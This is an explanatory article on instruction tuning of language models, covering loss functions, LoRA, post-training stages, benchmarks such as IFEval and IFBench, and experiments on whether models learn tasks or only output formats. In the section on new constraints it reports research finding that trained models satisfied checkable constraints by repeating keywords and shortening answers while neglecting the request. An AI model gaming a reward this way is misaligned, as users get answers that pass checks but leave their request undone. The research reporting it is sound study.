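# What instruction tuning teaches a language model, and what limits it

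## What instruction tuning is and how it is tested

Instruction tuning trains a language model to do what a user asks. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. They then train the base model further, or fine-tune it, on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. They use examples from many tasks because they want the model to follow instructions in general, including instructions for tasks that the examples leave out.

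A base model treats a request as the beginning of a text and continues it. In an example from the chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions often come in lists. An instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris. The base model may well have contained the fact already. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training after pretraining, describes the base model as having the knowledge but lacking the behavior. The main dispute about instruction tuning is how far that description holds.

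The distinction between base models and instruction-tuned models has become less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A late stage of their base training included instruction data and written-out reasoning, to prepare the models for later training. If a recent base model already follows instructions, it may have learned to do so from data like this rather than from ordinary web text.

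### The training objective

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define the objective as an average over all the examples. With *x* for an instruction, *y* for its response and *k* for the number of examples, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the model, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the whole response once it has the instruction. Training changes the weights so that this average, the loss, becomes as small as possible, which makes the target responses as probable as possible. Since a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a response is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the instruction and on the response so far. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models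 for Downstream Tasks*, accordingly writes the loss for one instruction *I* and a response of *n* tokens as

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

In one example from *Orca* (2023), the instruction is to put the words of a sentence in grammatical order, the input is "the quickly brown fox jumped", and the target response is "the brown fox jumped quickly". Before training, software puts the example into a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking. In the template that Hewitt and colleagues use, the sequence starts with a marker for the beginning of the text, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction and scrambled words, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a marker for the end of the text.

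The model receives the whole sequence, but the loss counts only the response and the end marker. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on a research agent, expresses this as a mask that multiplies each token's term by 1 if the assistant wrote the token, and by 0 if it belongs to the instruction or to text that a tool returned. Suppose that each word is one token and that the model currently gives the correct tokens these (invented) probabilities:

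| Scored token | Probability | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| brown | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| fox | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| jumped | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| quickly | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| end marker | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Whole response | 0.06 | 2.81 |

The loss for this example is 2.81, or about 0.47 per token. The next update pushes all six probabilities up, and pushes hardest on "quickly", the least likely of the six. For comparison, No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) notes that a per-token loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165.

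Training the model to predict the marker that ends each answer teaches it to stop. In a small exercise that accompanies The RLHF Book, the reader trains a one-billion-parameter base model on about 10,000 human-written examples. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives short answers and then stops.

This is the same loss as in pretraining, but the data, the mask and the size of the steps differ. For OLMo 2, an earlier model of the Olmo family, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. The mask is a convention. In a conversation of several turns, some developers score every reply by the assistant and others score only the last. Shi found that scoring the instruction as well helped most when instructions were long and outputs short, or when there were few examples.

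Anything that makes the target tokens more probable lowers the loss, whether or not the model understands the instruction. A model can therefore lower the loss somewhat by learning the usual length, tone or format of the responses, without using the content of the instruction.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model can change. This takes a great deal of memory, and many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction to it:

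$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, and the developer sets *r*, the rank, far below *d* and *k*. With *r* = 8, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, that this method cuts GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and memory use by a factor of three. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W*, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

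LoRA is based on the assumption that a small family of weight changes is enough to adapt a model. When a model tuned with LoRA learns little that is new, the cause may be this restriction as much as the instruction data.

### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions from many tasks. Zhang and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, but SFT is broader, because a developer can also use it to teach a single task, such as the exact syntax for calling a search engine.

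Instruction tuning is usually the first of several post-training steps in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning as the parts of a typical recipe. SFT needs a good response to copy, while preference training needs a judgement about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such judgements to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

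In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing a number with the correct answer or running tests on code. The update then makes the successful attempts more likely. This method uses no example responses to copy and no learned judge.

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and saw gains at each stage. They also trained a variant, RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, so SFT is not strictly necessary. Preference training is not strictly necessary either. Verma reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip it, and Marco DeepResearch went from SFT straight to reinforcement learning.

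Verma also gives a concrete reason for starting with SFT. His team wanted to train a search agent by reinforcement learning, but at first all its queries were malformed. Every attempt failed the format check and received the same reward, so the agent had no differences in reward to learn from. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed the check, and the agent could begin learning without any change to the reward function.

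The score of a finished model in 2026 therefore reflects the combined effects of all these stages. To learn what instruction tuning contributes, researchers have to compare the base model with the model right after SFT, or run the SFT stage alone, as most of the older experiments did.

### From converted tasks to chat data

Academic researchers in language processing built the first instruction data sets from the hundreds of labelled data sets they already had. They wrote templates that turned each labelled item into a request and an answer. For example, a pair of sentences labelled "entailment" becomes a question asking whether the second sentence is true if the first is, with the answer "yes". Google's FLAN used 62 of these labelled data sets. The model T0 was trained on P3, a collection of 170 English data sets with 2,052 templates. Super-NaturalInstructions was the largest, with 1,616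 tasks and five million items in 55 languages. All three projects tested whether training a model on some tasks would help it with others.

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the kinds of requests that people actually send to a model, rather than on benchmark tasks. Hired labellers wrote responses for SFT and ranked the model's outputs for RLHF. The labellers were not representative of users, and the data were almost entirely in English. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still lists both limits. Hewitt and colleagues recount that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, most builders of instruction datasets also shifted towards users' own goals.

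Few academic groups could pay for thousands of human answers. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca project showed how to avoid this expense cheaply by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Vicuna, Koala and WizardLM soon followed, all using responses from GPT models. *Orca*, which also took this approach, criticized these earlier projects for narrow tasks, simple queries, small datasets and evaluations that overstated the benefit. The method is still used. According to the RLHF Book, large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks, and about a million prompts are enough to produce an excellent starting point for the later stages of training.

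### Four kinds of score

Each time the data changed, researchers also changed how they measured success, and much of the disagreement about instruction tuning depends on which responses score well on those measures.

Exact match, the strictest measure, gives an output one point if it is the same string as the reference answer and zero otherwise. It suits tasks with a closed list of answers, such as a P3 item whose valid answers are "yes", "no" and "undetermined". If the reference is "yes", a model that writes "That would follow" gets zero, although its answer means the same thing. Some of the gain from instruction tuning on this measure can therefore come from learning which words count as answers.

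ROUGE-L gives partial credit for longer outputs. It finds the longest sequence of words that the output and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the output (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall). The score is the harmonic mean of the two. In the scrambled-sentence example, a model that merely copies the input, "the quickly brown fox jumped", shares the four words "the brown fox jumped" with the reference, so precision, recall and the score are all 4/5. Exact match would give this output zero, which is fair because the model has done none of the task.

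Open requests, such as a letter or a recipe, have no single reference answer, so researchers compare models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge may be a person but is usually a model. In AlpacaEval, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the tested model and a fixed opponent respond to 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that it would prefer the tested model's response in each pair. A model equal to the opponent would score 50%. Hewitt and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B as the opponent, and the base version of the same model won 2.4% of the time.

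The early judge tended to favor long responses, so a later version of AlpacaEval estimates what its preference would be if both responses were the same length. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those from human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But a win rate still measures a judge's preference, which can differ greatly from correctness. Ettinger and colleagues report that the older Qwen 2.5 32B scores 81.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 69.1. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen scores 13.4 and Olmo scores 78.1.

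IFEval doesn't use a judge. Its roughly 500 prompts contain demands that a short program can check, such as a minimum of 800 words or a response in double quotation marks. The check is objective but narrow, so a nonsensical response can meet the length requirement. A model that scores high on IFEval can also score much lower on other constraints of the same sort. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench, a newer test with different checkable demands, while Qwen 3 32B scores 86.5 and 37.3.

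### The three complaints

Zhang and colleagues begin their survey with the benefits of instruction tuning, then list three criticisms of it. They last revised the survey in October 2024, before training pipelines with verifiable rewards became common.

It is hard to write good instructions that properly cover the behaviour a developer wants, and existing instruction datasets are usually limited in size, diversity and creativity.

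Another concern is that instruction tuning improves a model only on tasks that are well represented in the training data. The survey bases this on a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, who fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT outputs. That is a special case of instruction tuning, and it is debatable how far the results apply to other kinds.

The most far-reaching complaint is that a tuned model picks up surface patterns, such as the output format, without learning the task. This complaint comes from Kung and Peng (2023). In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, they removed the meaning from the instructions in the training data, or supplied wrong examples, and found that the resulting models did about as well as models trained on the originals.

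## What it means for a task to be unseen

Whether instruction tuning helps only on the tasks in its data depends on what counts as a new task. Take entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose that an instruction set contains thousands of entailment questions about everyday sentences, all in one wording and all with the answer "yes" or "no". A test can then differ from the training data in at least five ways:

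| What is new | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| The input | The same question about a new pair of sentences |
| The wording of the instruction | "Can a reader infer the second sentence from the first?" instead of "If the first sentence is true, is the second true as well?" |
| A constraint on the answer | The same question, with a demand to justify the answer in exactly twelve words |
| The task, within a known type | Whether one clause of a contract follows from another, with "undetermined" as a third possible answer |
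| The type of task | Any entailment question, for a model whose instruction set contained translation and summaries but no entailment |

The list is ordered from the smallest change to the largest, but larger changes are not always harder for a model. A new type of task can have familiar answer choices, and a model that easily answers a question can fail when a single odd constraint is added.

Researchers also disagree about how new a task must be to count as unseen. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FLAN, notes that some earlier work required only that the same data set be absent from training. By that rule, a model trained on one set of entailment questions and tested on another is being tested on an unseen task. Wei and colleagues grouped their data sets into clusters by task type and counted a data set as unseen only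 if training had left out every cluster it belonged to.

### Unseen in fine-tuning, unseen in pretraining

All of these definitions compare the test only with the instruction-tuning data. The base model may already have learned an "unseen" task from its pretraining text, which can include logic exercises, bilingual web pages or even the test questions with their answers.

A developer can check the instruction set because it is a list of examples from known sources. For FLAN, removing entailment meant removing the entailment data sets by name. But FLAN's base model had trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens of web documents, conversations and Wikipedia, and nobody sorts that much text by task. A search for exact strings will find copies of the test questions but miss paraphrases and passages that teach the same skill in another form. Wei and colleagues tested translation as an unseen task, for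 example. Nobody had added text to the pretraining data to teach it, but about a tenth of that data was not in English, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn some French and German.

Outsiders cannot check even the instruction set of most commercial models, because the companies don't publish it. The best remedy is to write new test material after the model's training has ended. This works only until the material is public, because other developers can then train on it or on something similar.

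### New inputs and new wordings

Training reliably helps with new inputs. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built preference pairs from 433 of IFEval's prompts and altered versions of them, then tested on the remaining 108. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every demand in 90.7% of the test prompts, up from 71.2%. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) used one program to generate both the training and the test requests, each asking for a document on a given topic with particular content and formatting. Reinforcement learning on the training requests raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the test, LIFT-Bench, from 0.42 to 0.82 out of 1.

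New wordings caused more trouble, at least for the models of 2023. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for more than 80 tasks, and collected 319. Each model then answered the same test questions under instructions from its own training data and under the students' new ones. The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and from 14 tasks in the BIG-bench collection. Since the questions stayed the same, any difference in accuracy came from the instructions:

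| Model | Known instructions | New instructions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The drops average 3.8 points, somewhat less than the "over five points" in the paper's text, and they vary widely. On MMLU, accuracy changed by less than one point for four of the five models. On questions that required sorting an item into one of several classes, the 7B Alpaca model fell from 32.1 to 16.4. Sun and colleagues explain this difference by the activity the new instructions produced inside the models, which was much like that of the known instructions for MMLU but not for BIG-bench. Among Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, larger models were no more robust.

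A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* added summarization, where Flan-T5 3B lost 9.1 points on one collection of news articles and only 0.4 on another. That version left out Llama 2-Chat because Meta had not published the model's instruction data, so nobody could tell which wordings were new to it.

The 11B Flan-T5 did better on average with a wrong instruction from its training data than with a correct new one. When the task was to identify the language of a news commentary, the wrong instruction asked which category four words belong to. Both instructions call for a choice from a list, so the model may have relied on the instruction mainly for the form of the answer.

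Worked examples in the prompt remove much of this sensitivity. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained T5 models on Super-NaturalInstructions and then damaged the instructions for tasks outside the training set. On entailment, shuffling the instruction's words reduced accuracy from 40.1% to 8.6%. With two worked examples in the prompt, shuffling reduced it only from 46.6% to 41.5%. The examples helped even when the instruction belonged to a different, randomly chosen task, raising accuracy from 1.2% to 28.3%.

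Recent models handle new wordings much better, although their behavior still varies. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt for *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. For a prompt requesting a blog post of at least 400 words, one variant rephrases the request, another adds an unrelated formatting demand, and another changes the length to around 450 words. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but passed both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 61.6% and 27.9%.

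Much of that drop comes from requiring the model to pass all ten versions. If GPT-5 failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. Its score of 78.4% shows that small changes to a prompt can determine whether the model succeeds, but not that the variants were harder on average. Rephrasing had the smallest effect. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the original and three variants that added a formatting demand.

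### New constraints on the answer

IFEval uses only 25 kinds of constraint, and many developers train on synthetic data modeled on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether high IFEval scores carry over to other constraints. IFBench has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, attached to unreleased prompts from real users, for 300 test prompts in all. Many leading models, some with only two billion parameters, already scored above 80% on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

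Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than novelty. Training experiments are more informative, because they compare scores on the same test before and after training. In the following runs, none of the training constraints came from IFBench's 58:

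| Run | Training constraints | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B after DPO | IFEval's 25 and 29 new ones | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench | 71.2 → 76.4 | 27.0 → 43.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Variants of IFEval's | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Variants of IFEval's | 80.6 → 88.0 | 22.5 → 36.4 |

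Practicing some constraints helps with others, but the benefit varies. With nearly the same training recipe, Llama gained 13.9 points on IFBench and Qwen only 5.5. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to DPO on the same prompts, starting from a model trained only with SFT. Reinforcement learning did better, but mainly on the constraints it had practiced. It beat DPO by 8.9 points on IFEval and by only 3.4 on IFBench.

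A model can do worse on a constraint it has trained on even when only the number changes. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range, while models trained on a wider range that included the test range scored as well or better. They also left whole categories of constraint out of training. The IFEval score fell most when they left out length or keyword constraints, and barely changed when they left out constraints on upper and lower case or on formats such as JSON.

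A model can also score high on new constraints while doing worse on the task itself. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt posed a word problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords over and over and never solved the problem. Training also lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for general quality brought the win rate back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, only 4.5 points above its starting value, so most of the original gain on new constraints had depended on neglecting the rest of the request.

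Goldstein and colleagues saw the same thing in October 2026. During their IFTrain run, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and scores fell slightly on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two tests that also grade content. They count IFBench as familiar material for a model trained on IFTrain, because the two sets have similar constraints. If they are right, the 16-point gain is little evidence of how well the model follows new constraints. Training on their own set, which also rewards content, avoided the collapse in length but added less than one point on each of IFBench, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench.

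Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *VERIF*. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on 22,000 instructions with just five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. A program checked the first three, and a reasoning model judged the other two. Tülu's IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5. It improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including several it had not been trained on, although the trained types improved more. Its AlpacaEval score also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0, so this model was not satisfying the constraints at the expense of the task.

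This is transfer to constraints that were absent from the reinforcement learning stage. It is not clear that they were new to the model, since Tülu's developers had earlier used synthetic data aimed at following constraints. Peng and colleagues also found that the starting model passed over 20 points more of IFEval if it was allowed 64 attempts per prompt instead of one. It could often already produce a correct answer, and training made that answer more likely. IFBench's harder constraints leave less room for such an effect. (The paper's own "IFBench" is an unrelated benchmark for reward models.)

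The best IFBench scores have risen considerably since 2025. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was close to the top of a broader index of ability. Grok 4.3 has since taken first place on the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, with 83.3%.

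IFBench and its training set have been public since July 2025, so these scores may no longer measure performance on unseen constraints. A model with a low score may also understand the constraint, since some models put the task first when the two conflict, as when a recipe must not repeat any word. Newer tests still leave room for improvement. On the part of LIFT-Bench where every constraint applies to the whole answer, none of the 17 models that Goldstein and colleagues tested in 2026 scored above 0.85, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71.

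### New tasks and new types of task

LIFT-Bench also offers a clean test of a new task within a known type. Some of its requests have an outline and attach each constraint to one section, while others have no outline. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B only on requests with outlines, and its score on requests without them rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Training on a mixture of both raised it to 0.90, so training on the related task alone gave about two thirds of the gain from the mixture. When they trained the model only on requests without outlines and tested it on requests with them, the share was about half.

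Other changes of setting give similar results. Peng and colleagues trained only on single requests in English, yet the score on the third turn of conversations in several languages rose from 40.3 to 54.0. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Qwen3-4B was trained on about 900 examples with expert-written grading criteria. Its score for remembering instructions across a conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7% on an outside benchmark. The gain comes from a single training run, so its exact size is uncertain.

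FLAN remains the classic test of how a model handles new types of task. Wei and colleagues divided their 62 data sets into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment and entailment, and wrote ten instruction templates for each data set. To test each cluster, they fine-tuned a separate copy of a 137-billion-parameter base model on the other clusters. For the entailment test they also left out paraphrase data, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to judging entailment.

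The tuned models did better than the base model on most data sets. When neither had worked examples in the prompt, they also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets, using the best template for each. Tuning helped little where the task already looked like ordinary text prediction. It improved results on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which took the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph.

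In another experiment, Wei and colleagues held out entailment, common-sense reasoning and questions about facts, and trained on between one and seven of the other clusters. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose as they added clusters, except when they added sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. The variety of training tasks therefore affected performance even on types of task that were missing from the data.

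Model size mattered even more. Tuning on the same clusters improved held-out performance at 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity on the training tasks. Later small models overcame this limit. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, from a later project with a larger instruction set, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models of 2025 improved on constraints outside their training data.

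Wei and colleagues tested whether extra training on language tasks could explain the gains without the instructions. They trained one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labeled with the name of the data set. Both did much worse on held-out clusters than the instruction-tuned model. However, the model trained on bare inputs was at a disadvantage, because the test included instructions and its training had not.

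FLAN's new types of task are less new than they sound, for two reasons. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the prompt listed the valid options in both training and testing, so a model that had never trained on entailment still had to pick from a familiar kind of list. Also, the tuned model without worked examples generally did about as well as the base model with a few, or better. So the base model could already do many of these tasks when shown what was wanted.

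Models trained with current methods thus handle new inputs well, and the strongest also handle most new wordings. Their training largely carries over to related tasks, and it can carry over to a new type of task if the base model already has the ability. They do worst on new constraints, even though a new constraint is a much smaller change than a new type of task. A likely reason is that pretraining text contains many examples of entailment, because people often draw conclusions from what others write, but very few paragraphs with exactly two statements for every question.

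## Learning the output format instead of the task

A model that scores higher on an unseen task after tuning may have learned to do the task, or it may only have learned to write answers in the required format. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently, so a base model that can already judge entailment scores higher once tuning teaches it to answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A model that cannot judge entailment also scores higher once it learns to pick one of the three words at random, because it will be right about a third of the time.

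Both models have learned the output space, the set of validly formed answers. For the model that can judge entailment, learning this format is legitimate because it lets the model show an ability it already has. For the model that guesses, the format is a surface pattern, meaning a regularity in the training data, such as format, length, tone or wording, that raises the score without the model understanding the task. Kung and Peng used two ways to tell these cases apart. They worked out what a guesser would score, and they removed the meaning of an instruction while keeping its list of valid answers.

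### Instructions stripped of their meaning

They used the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions, with 756 tasks for training and 119 for testing. Every prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two worked examples and the item to answer. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on between 10 and 800 items per task, using either the original definitions or definitions reduced to the valid answers. For example, one original definition is an instruction to identify which of two middle sentences makes a short story implausible and to answer 1 or 2. The reduced version is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For open-ended tasks, such as writing a question about a paragraph, the reduced definition was empty.

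Models trained and tested on the reduced definitions did almost as well as models given the originals, on both classification and open-ended tasks. The result was similar for a 3-billion-parameter T0 model on T0's own data. It scored 61.93 overall with the original prompts and 60.69 with the reduced ones.

In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with a wrong one, whose answer had the right form but did not fit the input. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, though with 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better. Wrong examples at test time did more damage, lowering the scores of all the models, including the one trained on wrong examples. The drop came mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". So these models did make some use of the content of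 the examples in their prompts.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has followed an instruction or picked up a surface pattern, as one task shows. The model had to identify what a number in a text refers to, using one of seven labels. For 94% of the test items, the right answer was the label REFERENCE plus a phrase from the text. The model with the full definition chose REFERENCE 55% of the time, and the model with the reduced definition 4%. Neither got any of these answers exactly right, but partial matches put the first model 33.8 points ahead on ROUGE-L. Kung and Peng suspect that the first model simply picked up a word that occurs eight times in the definition. However, the definition also includes an instruction to prefer REFERENCE when two labels fit, so the model may have been following that instruction.

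### What a guesser would score

Picking a valid label at random gets 42.6% exact match on the classification tasks, because many of them have only a few labels. T5 gets 12.78% before tuning and 43% after tuning on a single item from each task, and the share of its answers that are valid labels rises from 27% to 97%.

These figures allow a rough check on how much of the gain is format. If every valid answer were a random guess, the score would be the share of valid answers times 42.6%:

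| T5, 770M | Valid answers | Expected from guessing | Actual exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27% | 11.5% | 12.78% |
| One item per task | 97% | 41.3% | 43% |
| 200 items per task | At most 100% | At most 42.6% | 52% |

With one item per task, guessing in the right format accounts for nearly the whole score. This calculation is only illustrative because it multiplies averages over tasks with different numbers of labels. A matching score also does not prove that the model is guessing, since the model could do well on some tasks and worse than chance on others.

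With 200 items per task, the tuned model scores 9.4 points higher than the guesser, whose output format is always correct, so format alone no longer explains the model's score. Format could explain roughly three quarters of the total gain of about 39 points over the untuned model.

Kung and Peng also used constrained decoding, in which software prevents the model from writing anything but a valid label. This takes format out of the comparison:

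| Model | Valid answers | Exact match | Exact match with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 100% | 42.65 | – |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.03 | 51.31 |
| T5, 770M, 10 items per task | 96.2% | 44.29 | 47.12 |

T0 appears worse than a guesser without the constraint, but it is the best of the three with it. T0 could do more of the classification than its unconstrained score showed, while the small T5 model had learned the format and could do little else. A plain exact-match score therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

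### Not needed or not used?

These experiments are the basis for a stronger claim, that instruction-tuned models do not use the meaning of their instructions. The argument has three steps:

1. Removing the meaning of the instructions from the training data costs little.
2. A model trained on the full instructions therefore does not use their meaning.
3. Its gains must then come from what is left, mainly the output format.

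Kung and Peng put their own conclusion more cautiously and say only that the gains *may* come from surface patterns.

How little the removal costs depends on the model. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, ran a similar experiment on the same collection of tasks with T5 models of two sizes. They removed different parts of the definitions, retrained the models, and tested them on held-out tasks with the same parts missing. All prompts kept two worked examples. The scores are ROUGE-L on classification tasks:

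| Definition in the prompt | T5, 770M | T5, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 60.20 | 70.82 |
| Without the explanations of the labels | 57.42 | 61.28 |
| Without the list of labels | 58.29 | 60.45 |
| Words in random order | 57.17 | 64.10 |
| None | 53.52 | 55.64 |
| Task category, domain, type of reasoning and labels only | 59.27 | 73.43 |

Removing the explanations of the labels lowered the 770-million-parameter model's score by 2.8 points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 9.5. Kung and Peng ran their main experiments on the smaller model, for which the explanations mattered less. Size alone doesn't explain the effect, though, because when they repeated the test with LLaMA-7B, its score fell by only about 3 points on either kind of task with reduced definitions.

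The last row of the table partly supports the critics, since a few tags worked as well as a carefully written definition. But the tags include the task's category, such as textual entailment, so they carry some of the meaning that Kung and Peng had removed.

Yin and colleagues also separated tasks whose labels had appeared in training from tasks with new labels. When the labels were familiar, removing the list of labels made no difference, but removing their explanations lowered the score by 13.2 points. When the labels were new, removing the list lowered the score by 15.9 points and removing the explanations lowered it by 6.1. This is strong evidence that models learn more than the output format. A familiar label such as "yes" can mean that one sentence follows from another, or that a comment is toxic. A model that had learned only the set of possible outputs would not lose 13 points when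 the explanations were removed.

The removal seems to do even less harm in recent, much larger models. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples. They garbled some or all of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.1 on MMLU after training on clean instructions and 78.6 when every instruction was garbled. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 82.3 and 82.0. But the base model already scored 75.8 and 80.2 on the same tests, so tuning had added little that garbling could undo. Most of the changes also affected only about a quarter of the words, and a reader could usually still work out the request.

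A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids both problems. Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca's instructions with responses by GPT-4. This raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true and informative, from 33.5 to 60.2. When they shuffled all the words in every training instruction, the score was 61.3. So on this test, the model still improved greatly when the instructions had no grammar. But the instructions kept their words, and the responses may have taught the model most of what the test rewards, much as training on responses alone can.

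A model trained on full instructions may still use their meaning, even when removing that meaning doesn't lower performance. Kung and Peng tested each model on the same kind of definition it had trained on, so their result shows that a model can do without the meaning, but it is little evidence of what a model does when the meaning is there. Each experiment also left one source of information about the task intact. The worked examples still showed the task when the definitions were reduced, and the definition still described it when the examples were wrong.

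Kung and Peng ran a more direct test on Alpaca-7B, which had been trained on ordinary instructions. They removed the meaning from its instructions only at test time and left one worked example in the prompt. On open-ended tasks, its ROUGE-L score fell from 44.40 to 34.80 without the task definition. On classification, where the reduced definition still listed the labels, exact match fell only from 45.08 to 41.66. Alpaca clearly used the definition when the output space alone did not determine what to write.

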